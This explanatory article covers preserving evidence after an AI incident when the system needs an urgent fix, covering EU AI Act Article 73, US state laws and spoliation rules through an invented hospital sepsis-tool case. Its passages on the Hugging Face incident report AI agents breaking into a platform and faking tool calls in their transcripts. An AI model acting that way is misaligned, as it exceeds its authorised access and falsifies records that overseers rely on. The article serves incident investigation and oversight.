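# Preserving evidence after an AI incident when the system needs an urgent fix

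## What an AI incident leaves behind, and what a fix removes

Preserving evidence after an AI incident means keeping the AI system, and the records of what it did, in a condition that lets investigators work out later why it caused harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an AI incident, following the OECD, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. After such an event, the people who run the system usually want to change it quickly, since it may do the same harm again. Investigators want it left as it was, because many of the usual fixes overwrite what they need to examine.

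Computer security has long had a version of this problem. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020), a joint advisory by the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, lists fixing the affected machines before anyone has secured their data as the first common mistake. After an ordinary break-in, an investigator can go back to the copied disk as often as necessary. This is harder with an AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that the investigator may never have held the model, and that the supplier may have since updated or retired it.

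In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI tool to screen 400 patients a day for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can kill within hours. A language model reads each patient's notes, vital signs and blood results, looks up the hospital's sepsis protocol, and either raises an alert or doesn't. The company that developed the tool and supplies it under its own name is the provider. The hospital, which uses the tool in its work, is the deployer. One night the provider installs an update, and the tool begins to miss cases. A doctor notices ten days later, after 4,000 screenings. The provider has a fix ready that afternoon, and another 400 patients are due to be screened the next day, starting in the morning.

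### What the system holds

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a fairly complete inventory of the evidence in an AI system, and Ezell and colleagues list what investigators need from developers and deployers. Applied to the hospital's tool, the two lists come to something like this:

| Evidence | Usual holder | How long it lasts if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the learned numbers that, with the surrounding software, determine how the model behaves (a copy saved at one moment is a checkpoint) | Provider | As long as the provider keeps the file |
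| Code and container images: the program around the model, bundled with the libraries it needs | Provider, plus the hospital for any part it runs itself | Until a new release replaces them or a clean-up job deletes old images |
| System prompt and settings: standing instructions to the model, the alert threshold, the degree of randomness in its answers | Whoever configured them, often both | Until the next edit, unless someone keeps old versions |
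| Retrieval data: the protocol and other documents the model looks up | Hospital | Until someone adds, removes or re-indexes a document |
| Agent memory: notes the tool keeps on a patient between checks | Either, depending on where the tool stores them | Until the tool overwrites them or someone resets it |
| Inputs and outputs: the patient data sent in, the alert or its absence | Both, if both log them | Often 30 days or less at the provider; at the hospital, whatever its own policy allows |
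| Reasoning transcripts: text the model writes on its way to an answer | Mostly the provider | As for outputs, where anyone stores them at all |
| Tool calls: for instance a request to the laboratory database, and the reply | Hospital, if its software records them | By local policy |
| Access logs: who signed in and what they changed | Each party for its own machines | By local policy; the five-country advisory recommends at least a year |
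| Training data and training records | Provider | The most durable item, and the hardest for a hospital to reach |
| Records of changes | Provider for the model, hospital for its own settings | Indefinitely, provided somebody wrote them |

Some evidence is too short-lived to include in the table. The data in the working memory of the processors that run the model may last only until the next request. The assembled context is the full text the model received for one patient, with instructions, blood results and retrieved passages joined together. It usually disappears when the request ends, unless someone logged it. In the hospital's case, it would show whether the model received the relevant page of the protocol.

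Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank this evidence from most to least volatile. They observe that the most volatile evidence survives only if someone had already switched on logging. The most durable evidence, the weights and training data, is often the best guide to the cause, but the provider holds it and the organisation that first saw the harm can't access it. Their ranking is a proposal that hasn't yet been tested on a body of real investigations, but the pattern fits the hospital well enough. The hospital can save its own logs and documents tonight, but it has to ask the provider for the model.

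How long a customer has to request records depends on the provider's terms. OpenAI, which sells access to its models through a programming interface (API), keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses interface stores answers for 30 days by default. Files, document stores and fine-tuning jobs remain until the customer deletes them. The temporary containers in which its models run code lose their contents when they expire, and cached intermediate calculations are deleted within 24 hours. Enterprise customers can download compliance logs, but these also last 30 days, so a customer who wants a longer record has to keep downloading them.

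Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for API inputs and outputs, and up to two years for material that the company's classifiers flag as a breach of its usage policy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* is more specific and less reassuring for an investigator, because by default the company doesn't retain conversation content, except for certain recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Transcripts from agents that Anthropic hosts persist until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's memory tool writes to the customer's own storage, so the customer decides how long to keep that data.

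Both companies also offer zero data retention, which means that, with some exceptions, the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering. A hospital has good privacy reasons to ask for this, but it then depends almost entirely on its own logs. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases. Under an ordinary 30-day retention period, the provider's record of the first missed patient has at most twenty days left, because the doctor noticed on day ten. A slow exchange between two legal departments could take longer than that.

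### What each fix overwrites

Model weights are among the more durable evidence in the volatility ranking, but a deployment script can delete them in a minute, so a repair is more likely to destroy them than the passage of time is.

Suspension takes a system out of use without changing it. The hospital switches the tool off and its nurses screen by hand. Every other response alters something, and that difference matters in law as well as in engineering. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends pausing access to the model early on, along with securing the logs and recording which versions were running.

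Suspension still creates problems for an investigator. Powering down a server clears its memory, and the 30-day periods keep running even when nobody is using the tool. Investigators can also lose access to the system. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI afterwards "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they could not query that model during their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

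A patch changes the code, prompt, filters or settings but leaves the model's weights as they are. Suppose the provider makes the tool more sensitive by lowering its alert threshold. The model and the logs remain intact. The old threshold is a single number that is easy to save, but it is lost if an engineer edits the live file and nobody writes down the previous value.

Cleaning out data can delete the best evidence of what went wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide for security teams, suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history of a compromised model that has a memory. For contaminated data, it suggests removing the bad entries and rebuilding the index that the model searches. The framework does call for forensic copies before containment, including copies of the weights and the state of the document store. But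 that advice appears below the containment steps in the same table cell, so an engineer working down the list would reach the reset before the instruction to make copies.

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version, can leave all the evidence intact or destroy nearly all of it. If the provider stores each version under its own number, it can roll back by pointing the hospital's traffic at the old version. The faulty version remains stored, and anyone with permission can start it again. If an administrator instead restores the whole machine from a backup made the night before the update, the restored disk overwrites the faulty weights, the new settings, the tool's notes on its patients and any logs stored only on that machine. Ten days of evidence are lost, except for whatever someone had already copied elsewhere. Both operations are called rollback and both get the old tool working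 again, so a hospital that hears only "we've rolled it back" can't tell which one took place.

Something close to the second case happened during the OpenAI incident, though nobody intended it as a fix. Some of the containers the agents worked in were reset. According to Wijk and colleagues, a reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but the messages the agent had already posted to a shared board outside the container remained.

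Retraining produces a new checkpoint with different weights, and the old one can survive if the provider routinely keeps old checkpoints. The training data may be at greater risk. A provider that suspects some examples are bad will want to remove them before retraining, and if it edits the only copy, nobody can later test whether those examples caused the misses.

Rebuilding a server and rotating credentials are mainly for incidents that involve an intruder. Rebuilding wipes a machine and reinstalls it from a clean image, which removes the contents of its memory, its running processes, the intruder's tools and any logs that existed only there. Weights and logs on other machines stay intact. Rotating credentials, which means replacing passwords, keys and access tokens, overwrites very little. The old credentials stop working, but the model and its records stay as they were. The Canadian Centre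 for Cyber Security still warns against hasty resets, because an intruder probably has other credentials and will switch to them, or create new ones, before the responders know how far the break-in extends.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials, and reconstructed the attack's timeline from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. A good event log was enough to establish what the intruder had done and in what order, but explaining why a model failed to flag a septic patient may require other evidence.

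### Why investigators want the system as well as its logs

Suppose the hospital's logs are perfect. One entry shows that at 3:10 a.m. the tool received a high lactate reading, a common warning sign of sepsis, and raised no alert. That week, the provider's update had changed the model's weights and raised the alert threshold, and the hospital had independently replaced the sepsis protocol in its document store. Any of these three changes could explain the missed alert, and the log entry might look the same in each case.

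An investigator has to run the tool to separate the effects of these changes. They can feed the missed patients' records to each of the eight combinations of old and new weights, threshold and protocol. If the misses appear wherever the new threshold does, the threshold caused them and the fix is to change one number. If they appear wherever the new weights do, lowering the threshold may catch some of these patients but leave the fault in place for others. The misses might also appear only when the new weights and new threshold run together, in which case each change could have passed its own test before release. Something similar may have happened in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

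If the provider has deleted the faulty weights, four of the eight runs are impossible, including the one that matches the setup the hospital was using on the night of the incident.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm suspects a corrupted entry in its document store, tests it, and finds that the entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. The provider, which has the weights and the fine-tuning data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator has only transcripts and a version label. It learns that the provider has since updated the model, and can reach only a low-confidence conclusion. An invented case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how much the strength of a finding depends on what an investigator can still run.

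Some tests require the training data and the means of training on it, as well as the deployed system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would like investigators to run ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

Logs can also mislead. A bad plan sometimes appears outright in a reasoning transcript, but the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the model's answer. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also falsified parts of the record. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the ones they saw were small in scale. Investigators can check such records against a working copy of the system.

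A rerun requires the same model version and software environment, and preferably the same random seed and settings. Even then, a language model may answer differently, which is one reason the Coalition for Secure AI wants the original outputs kept as well.

People take four positions on how much of this is worth protecting while 400 patients a day need screening. The first is to leave the system unaltered until investigators have examined it, suspending it if it is dangerous. The second is to repair it at once, because protecting future patients matters more than explaining how a past one was harmed. The third is to take a snapshot (a complete saved copy of the weights, code, settings, connected data and logs) and then repair the live system. The fourth is to let an investigating authority decide when anyone may alter the system or put it back into use.

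## What AI law says about altering a system after an incident

The European Union's AI Act deals with this problem in one sentence of Article 73, which is on reporting serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers much the same harms as the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

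### What Article 73(6) requires

The European Commission's *Article 73* page reproduces the amended text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under that text, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it without delay. If altering the system may affect a later evaluation of the causes, paragraph 6 forbids the provider to carry out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" before informing the competent authorities "of such action".

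The rule binds only the provider. The hospital doesn't breach paragraph 6 if it replaces the sepsis protocol in its document store on the evening of the discovery, even though the old protocol may be why the tool missed patients. The provider must inform the authority before altering the system, but the article doesn't require it to get permission or wait for a reply.

The words "such action" mean that the provider has to tell the authority about the planned alteration, not only that an incident has occurred. For example, the provider could write that it will restore last month's weights at six this evening and that this will overwrite the current ones. An official who receives that message can at least telephone and ask for a copy of the current weights.

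It makes more sense to apply the restriction from the moment a provider starts looking for the cause than from when it files its report. A provider might argue for the later date because paragraph 6 opens with the words "Following the reporting". But a provider has to report when it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it usually can't do that without some investigating. If the restriction didn't apply to this early work, the provider could take the system apart before reporting.

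Reports usually go to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. Some cases now go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this larger enforcement role among the main changes of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act in July 2026. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system, with exceptions for some sectors that have their own regulators. A small firm that built its sepsis tool on another company's language model would therefore report to a national authority.

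### Does a repair count as an investigation?

The hospital's provider wants to install a fix, which may not count as an investigation. Whether the provider must give notice first depends on how one reads the sentence.

On the strict reading, the ban on altering the system before notifying the authorities applies whatever the purpose of the change. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says roughly that, until the authorities have been informed, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect the evaluation of causes. This description omits the word "investigation", so it covers repairs as well as tests. The text doesn't bar every change, though, because it covers only alterations that may affect a later evaluation. If the provider lowers the tool's alert threshold and records the old value, anyone can set it back, and it's hard to see what the evaluation has lost. Restoring a whole disk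 over the faulty weights, however, would make half the tests described earlier impossible.

On the narrow reading, the restriction covers only alterations made to find something out. It applies to an engineer who retrains the model on a reduced dataset to see whether the misses disappear, but not to one who installs a patch so that the tool will work tomorrow. One argument for this reading is that the drafters could have simply written that the provider shall not alter the system, but chose more specific wording.

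The best textual argument for the strict reading is the preceding sentence of paragraph 6, which says of the provider's necessary investigations, "This shall include a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action." Corrective action is the legal term for a fix, withdrawal, disabling or recall that removes a risk or a breach. Grammatically, the repair is therefore part of the investigation. A repair that overwrites the weights would be an investigation that involves altering the system, and the provider would have to inform the authorities before making it.

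That argument looks weaker next to the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which is almost certainly the source of the AI Act's sentence. Article 89 of that regulation provides, in nearly the same words, that a manufacturer may not perform an investigation that involves altering the device, or a sample of the batch, in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities. Article 89 also includes corrective action in the investigation, as the AI Act does. But Article 87 has a separate rule for repairs. A manufacturer must report a "field safety corrective action", such as a recall or a modification of devices already in use, before carrying it out, unless urgency requires it to act immediately.

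If the restriction on altering covered every repair just because corrective action is part of the investigation, Article 89 would require advance notice of an urgent device repair, while Article 87 would excuse it. The drafters can hardly have intended both. In device law, the restriction more plausibly concerns destructive examination, such as cutting open the only failed implant to look at its battery.

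The AI Act adopted the medical device rules' restriction on altering a system but has no counterpart to their Article 87 rule on repairs, so both readings of the restriction have odd results. On the narrow reading, a provider could overwrite a faulty model as a repair without advance notice, whereas the manufacturer of a faulty infusion pump would have to report first unless the matter was urgent. The evidence that is easier to destroy would therefore get less protection. On the strict reading, every repair that may affect the evidence needs advance notice, with no exception for urgency, so AI providers would face a stricter rule than device manufacturers when a repair is urgent.

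The Commission has taken the strict side, at least in draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats any change that could negatively affect the assessment as an alteration that requires notice, without asking why the provider made it. It gives three groups of factors to consider:

- changes to components directly involved in the incident, including software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes;
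- changes that affect the availability of data, such as overwriting training datasets or disabling monitoring tools;
- changes that make it harder to reconstruct the sequence of events, such as modifying log files, sensor data or decision-making algorithms.

Nearly every fix in the hospital case would fall on this list. Lowering the alert threshold is a configuration change, and the provider's new release is a software update. Removing suspect examples from the only copy of the training data matches the second group almost word for word. The factors are only considerations, so a provider with a good copy of the old version could argue that a software update hadn't harmed the assessment. Switching the tool off isn't on the list, though a provider that shut down its monitoring at the same time would have a problem.

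The draft has limited authority. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice, the draft came out on 26 September and was open for comment until 7 November. The questionnaire for the Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* describes it as a working document that doesn't prejudge the final decision. The list of factors ends in a bracketed ellipsis, evidently a placeholder for more entries. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. A provider should check for a later text before relying on the draft's wording, and even final guidance wouldn't bind a court.

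The narrow reading probably fits the wording and its origins better, but a provider would be unwise to act on it. The regulator that receives the report is likely to follow the Commission, and complying with the strict reading only takes a message that someone can write in an hour. The narrow reading is more useful as a defence for a provider that repaired the system first in a real emergency and told the authority afterwards.

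### The duties to stop and to repair

Other parts of the AI Act call for the provider and the hospital to act. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider that its high-risk system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

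Article 20 requires immediate action but allows a choice of measures. Disabling a system can satisfy it, and normally leaves the weights and settings unchanged. The provider can therefore switch the sepsis tool off at once, send its notice, and install the fix afterwards. The duty to act immediately is harder to reconcile with the duty to give notice first when nobody can safely switch the system off, as with software that balances an electricity grid, because the provider may have to alter the running system within minutes.

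Article 20 also has a narrow trigger. It applies only when a system fails to conform to the Act or presents a risk, and a tool that meets every requirement and performs at its documented accuracy can still harm a patient.

Article 26 covers deployers. If the hospital has reason to think that using the tool according to its instructions may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the tool. If it has identified a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

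Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to repair the tool, but the hospital must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they are under its control. It must keep them for a period suited to the tool's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic commonly keep API data for only 30 days, although the logs the Act requires are records of events and needn't include every prompt and answer. The Act has no matching rule for the hospital's other evidence, such as its document store and the settings it configured.

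If the hospital can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the hospital, as deployer, with the necessary adjustments. The Commission's draft treats a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. The hospital would then have to report the incident itself and, presumably, follow the restriction on altering the system too. It could therefore replace its protocol documents on the first evening without telling the authority, but should tell the authority first if it waits until the second day.

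### How an early notice removes most of the conflict

Article 73 sets three outer limits for the report, all counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", meaning, roughly, a breach that harms people's collective interests across several member states;
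- 10 days if a person has died;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

These limits are the longest a provider may wait. The provider must report immediately once it establishes that the system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

The article also permits an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one, which lets a provider repair a system quickly and still comply with paragraph 6. The provider can give notice on the first afternoon, when it knows only that patients came to harm, that the tool was probably involved, and what it proposes to change. If it thought it had to explain the incident before reporting it, it would have to either repair the tool without notice or leave it broken for days.

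The sepsis case fits the Commission's idea of causation quite well. One example in the draft is an AI system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition they would otherwise have found easily. Suppose that one of the missed patients has died, that the doctor makes the connection on a Monday, and that the tool is an ordinary high-risk system. (In the EU it would probably be a medical device as well, which changes the reporting route.)

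| When | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 p.m. | The hospital suspends the tool, starts screening by hand, and informs the provider and then the authority | Article 26 |
| Monday, 4 p.m. | The provider has a fix ready and copies the faulty version | No rule in Article 73 requires the copy |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | The provider sends an incomplete report that describes the fix and what it will overwrite | Article 73(4), (5) and (6) |
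| Monday, 6 p.m. | The provider installs the fix | Article 20 |
| Tuesday morning | The hospital screens the next patients, with the repaired tool if it trusts the repair and by hand if it doesn't | Article 26 |
| Wednesday | Last day to report, had this been a critical-infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Article 73(3) |
| The next Monday | The authority must have taken appropriate measures by now | Article 73(8) |
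| Day 10 | Last day to report a death | Article 73(4) |
| Day 15 | Last day to report, had the patient survived with serious harm | Article 73(2) |

Giving notice first delays the repair by an hour, during which nurses are screening by hand anyway. If the provider instead treated day 10 as its deadline, repairing the tool on the first Monday and reporting nine days later, it would meet the outer limit for reporting a death. But on the strict reading it would already have breached paragraph 6, and it would struggle to show that it reported immediately.

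The early notice doesn't preserve any evidence. The provider in this example could send its message at five o'clock, delete the faulty weights at six, and still comply with paragraph 6. The authority has up to seven days to take measures, but an official would have only an hour to read the report, see that the fix will destroy the weights, and object. Paragraph 6 is therefore a fairly weak preservation rule, though it gives the authority a chance to intervene and creates a record that the provider knew what it was about to overwrite. The faulty version remains available because the provider voluntarily copies it at four o'clock.

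Giving notice can also be harder than it appears from the table. A provider whose tool runs in hospitals in twelve countries has to report in each country where the incident occurred, so it needs to know before anything goes wrong which authority to write to. The notice will be accurate only if somebody in the company knows which kind of rollback the engineers are about to perform.

### Which of these rules apply now

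The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but not every article discussed here. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 19, 20 and 26. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026.

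| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 73: report, and inform before altering | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 19, 20 and 26: keep logs, correct, suspend | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55: report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

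The restriction on altering a system is formally in force, but the duties to suspend and repair it are not. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the extension as covering most of the high-risk obligations under Chapter III.

Article 73 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which decides which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. One can argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 73 has nothing to apply to before then. One can also argue that the legislators could have postponed Article 73 too and chose not to. Recital 40, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Omnibus, mentions only Sections 1 to 3. The legislators justify the delay there by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, but a provider doesn't need a technical standard to report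 a death.

Recital 42 supports the opposite reading. It deals with machinery, which the Omnibus moved to separate legislation. The Commission must add requirements to that legislation that correspond to several AI Act articles, including Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 to align with the high-risk rules. For machinery, at least, the legislators seem to have expected incident reporting to start with the rest of the high-risk regime. The legal position is unsettled. An authority that tried to penalise a provider for breaching paragraph 6 in early 2027 could expect a serious challenge, but a provider loses very little by giving notice anyway.

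Article 111 treats older systems differently. As the European Union explains it in recital 39, a type of high-risk system already lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without additional obligations as long as its design remains unchanged. If the design changes significantly after that date, the full set of high-risk rules applies, including a conformity assessment. After an incident, a provider would then have a regulatory reason to choose a small patch over a thorough redesign, even where the redesign would be safer, and might find returning to the old version more attractive still. How often this will matter depends on which changes count as significant, and lowering an alert threshold presumably doesn't.

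Device law matters more than most of this for the hospital's tool. Software that predicts sepsis in individual patients would ordinarily be a medical device in the EU, and Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports about devices to breaches of fundamental-rights law. The provider would report the missed cases and the death to the device authority under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Its reporting deadlines are also 2, 10 and 15 days, though with somewhat different triggers. The provider therefore already has a binding duty to inform the authority before an investigation that alters the tool, and to announce its fix in advance unless the fix is urgent. With 400 patients due in the morning, the provider might well claim urgency, but the claim is less convincing because the hospital can screen by hand.

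The AI Act's separate duty to correct the tool, in Article 20, may also become narrower for devices than for other systems. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit Articles 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify how.

### General-purpose models

Different rules cover the large models that many AI tools depend on. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models.

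Article 55 does not restrict altering the model. A developer could retrain its model on the night of an incident, delete the old checkpoint, and report both afterwards. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't add a restriction, because it expressly excludes these models. The gap is strange because the rule requiring notice before alteration applies to the firm that built the hospital tool, which may never have had a copy of the underlying model's weights.

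The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds some detail. Signatories agree to make a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also agree to gather information about the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the root cause, and to keep the resulting documentation for at least five years. This comes closer to a preservation duty than anything in Article 55, but it covers only documentation, so a developer could keep careful records about a checkpoint and still delete the checkpoint itself.

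The Code's commitments on risk are stronger than those on evidence. Signatories commit to taking appropriate measures if they find the systemic risk from their model unacceptable. These measures can include restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, which may amount to a repair or a shutdown. An incident doesn't automatically lead to either, because the commitment depends on the signatory's own assessment of the risk.

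Even the scope of the duty to report is uncertain. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

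### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

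The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Ten days of missed sepsis cases at one hospital wouldn't normally qualify, and the firm that supplies the tool probably never trained a frontier model.

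For incidents that do qualify, SB 53 requires only a report. The report must include the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident and a short, plain description. The statute doesn't require the developer to keep the model as it was, repair it or switch it off. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

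SB 53 can still require preservation indirectly. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can choose whether to include a promise to copy the weights before any repair, but if they do, California's attorney general can enforce it.

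Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on terms that brought it close to the California law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting period of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred. This gives the state an earlier chance to ask for the model, but reporting an incident doesn't oblige the developer to delay a repair until someone asks. In either state, a developer that has reported on time must look outside AI law to learn whether it may delete the faulty checkpoint, starting with the duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit.

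## What courts and data-protection law require

In the United States, anyone who can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must keep the evidence relevant to it. This duty comes from court decisions, so it can cover a faulty checkpoint even where SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only a report. Failing to keep the evidence is called spoliation. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona defined spoliation to include materially altering evidence as well as destroying it. An engineer can therefore commit spoliation by patching the only copy of a system.

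### When the duty to preserve begins

The duty to preserve evidence can begin long before anyone sues. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, describes a case in which a supermarket lost video evidence after a customer's fall. The judge penalised the store because it knew ten days after the accident that the customer had hired a lawyer.

In the sepsis case, the hospital and the provider could probably foresee a claim on the afternoon the doctor connected a death with the tool. They wouldn't have to answer for records their systems had deleted automatically before then. The committee that drafted the current federal rule on lost electronic evidence also warned judges against hindsight, in notes reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*. Early warnings often give little idea of what a lawsuit will be about, and on the first afternoon the provider may know only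 that the tool is raising fewer alerts than usual.

Once the duty begins, a company normally issues a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter in the lawsuit. For an AI system, the hold has to reach whoever runs the 30-day log deletion, the clean-up of old container images and the script that installs new releases. Engineers could easily overlook a hold that mentions only emails and documents.

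The duty also covers evidence that another organisation stores if the party controls it, and a contractual right to obtain the evidence can be enough to establish control. A hospital whose contract entitles it to the provider's logs could face sanctions if it lets them expire without asking for them. In one securities case, a bankrupt telecoms group split into NTL Europe, which inherited the lawsuit, and New NTL, which took the records and later destroyed many of them in a computer upgrade. The court penalised NTL Europe, partly because its agreement with New NTL entitled it to the records.

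### Rule 37(e), step by step

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) limits what a federal court may do when a party loses "electronically stored information". As the federal judge Grimm (2015) explained when the current version took effect, the rule doesn't create a duty to preserve, but leaves the judge-made duty in place. The text, printed in the Supreme Court of the United States' *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2015), takes a court through five questions:

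| Question for the court | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Had the duty to preserve begun when the material disappeared? | No sanction under this rule | Next question |
| Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps? | No sanction under this rule | Next question |
| Is it impossible to restore or replace the material? | No sanction under this rule | Next question |
| Did the loss harm another party's case ("prejudice")? | No sanction unless the court finds intent | Measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
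| Did the party intend to deprive another party of the material? | Only the measures for prejudice | The court may presume the material was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment |

The test for reasonable steps is objective, so good intentions aren't enough. But the rule doesn't require perfection, and judges should consider the cost of preservation and the party's resources. Under the committee's notes, a party may use a cheaper method if it is "substantially as effective" as a more expensive one. An AI provider with a complete, working copy of the faulty version therefore has a strong argument that it needn't leave that version running in the hospital.

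A copy also helps with the third question, since information that survives elsewhere isn't lost. A provider that overwrites the live weights but has the same file in a backup faces no consequences under the rule. Without a backup, weights are hard to replace, because training involves random choices and small numerical differences between runs. Retraining on the same data would probably produce a similar model, but it might not miss the same patients.

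If the material is gone and the loss has damaged the other side's case, the court can let the jury hear about the loss, bar the responsible party from using certain evidence, or treat particular facts as established. The rule doesn't specify who has to prove the damage. That flexibility is useful when nobody can examine the missing material to judge its importance.

The harshest measures require proof of intent, and even gross negligence isn't enough. The committee reasoned that a careless party might just as easily have lost evidence that would have helped its own case. Before 2015, several federal appeals courts let judges tell juries to assume that evidence lost through negligence would have hurt the party that lost it.

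### Two teams that overwrite the same model

Suppose the hospital and the provider are American, and nobody has threatened to sue. At six on Monday evening, the provider's engineers install the fix, overwriting the faulty weights without copying them because they want the tool to work by the morning.

The duty to preserve evidence had probably begun, because the engineers' employer knew that a patient had died after the tool raised no alert. The employer would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to preserve the old weights. The weights of even a very large language model take up only a few terabytes, and the nurses were screening by hand while the engineers worked. The danger to patients justifies installing new weights, but it doesn't explain why the engineers didn't copy the old ones. The employer would have a stronger argument if nobody could safely switch the system off and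 copying it would have delayed the repair.

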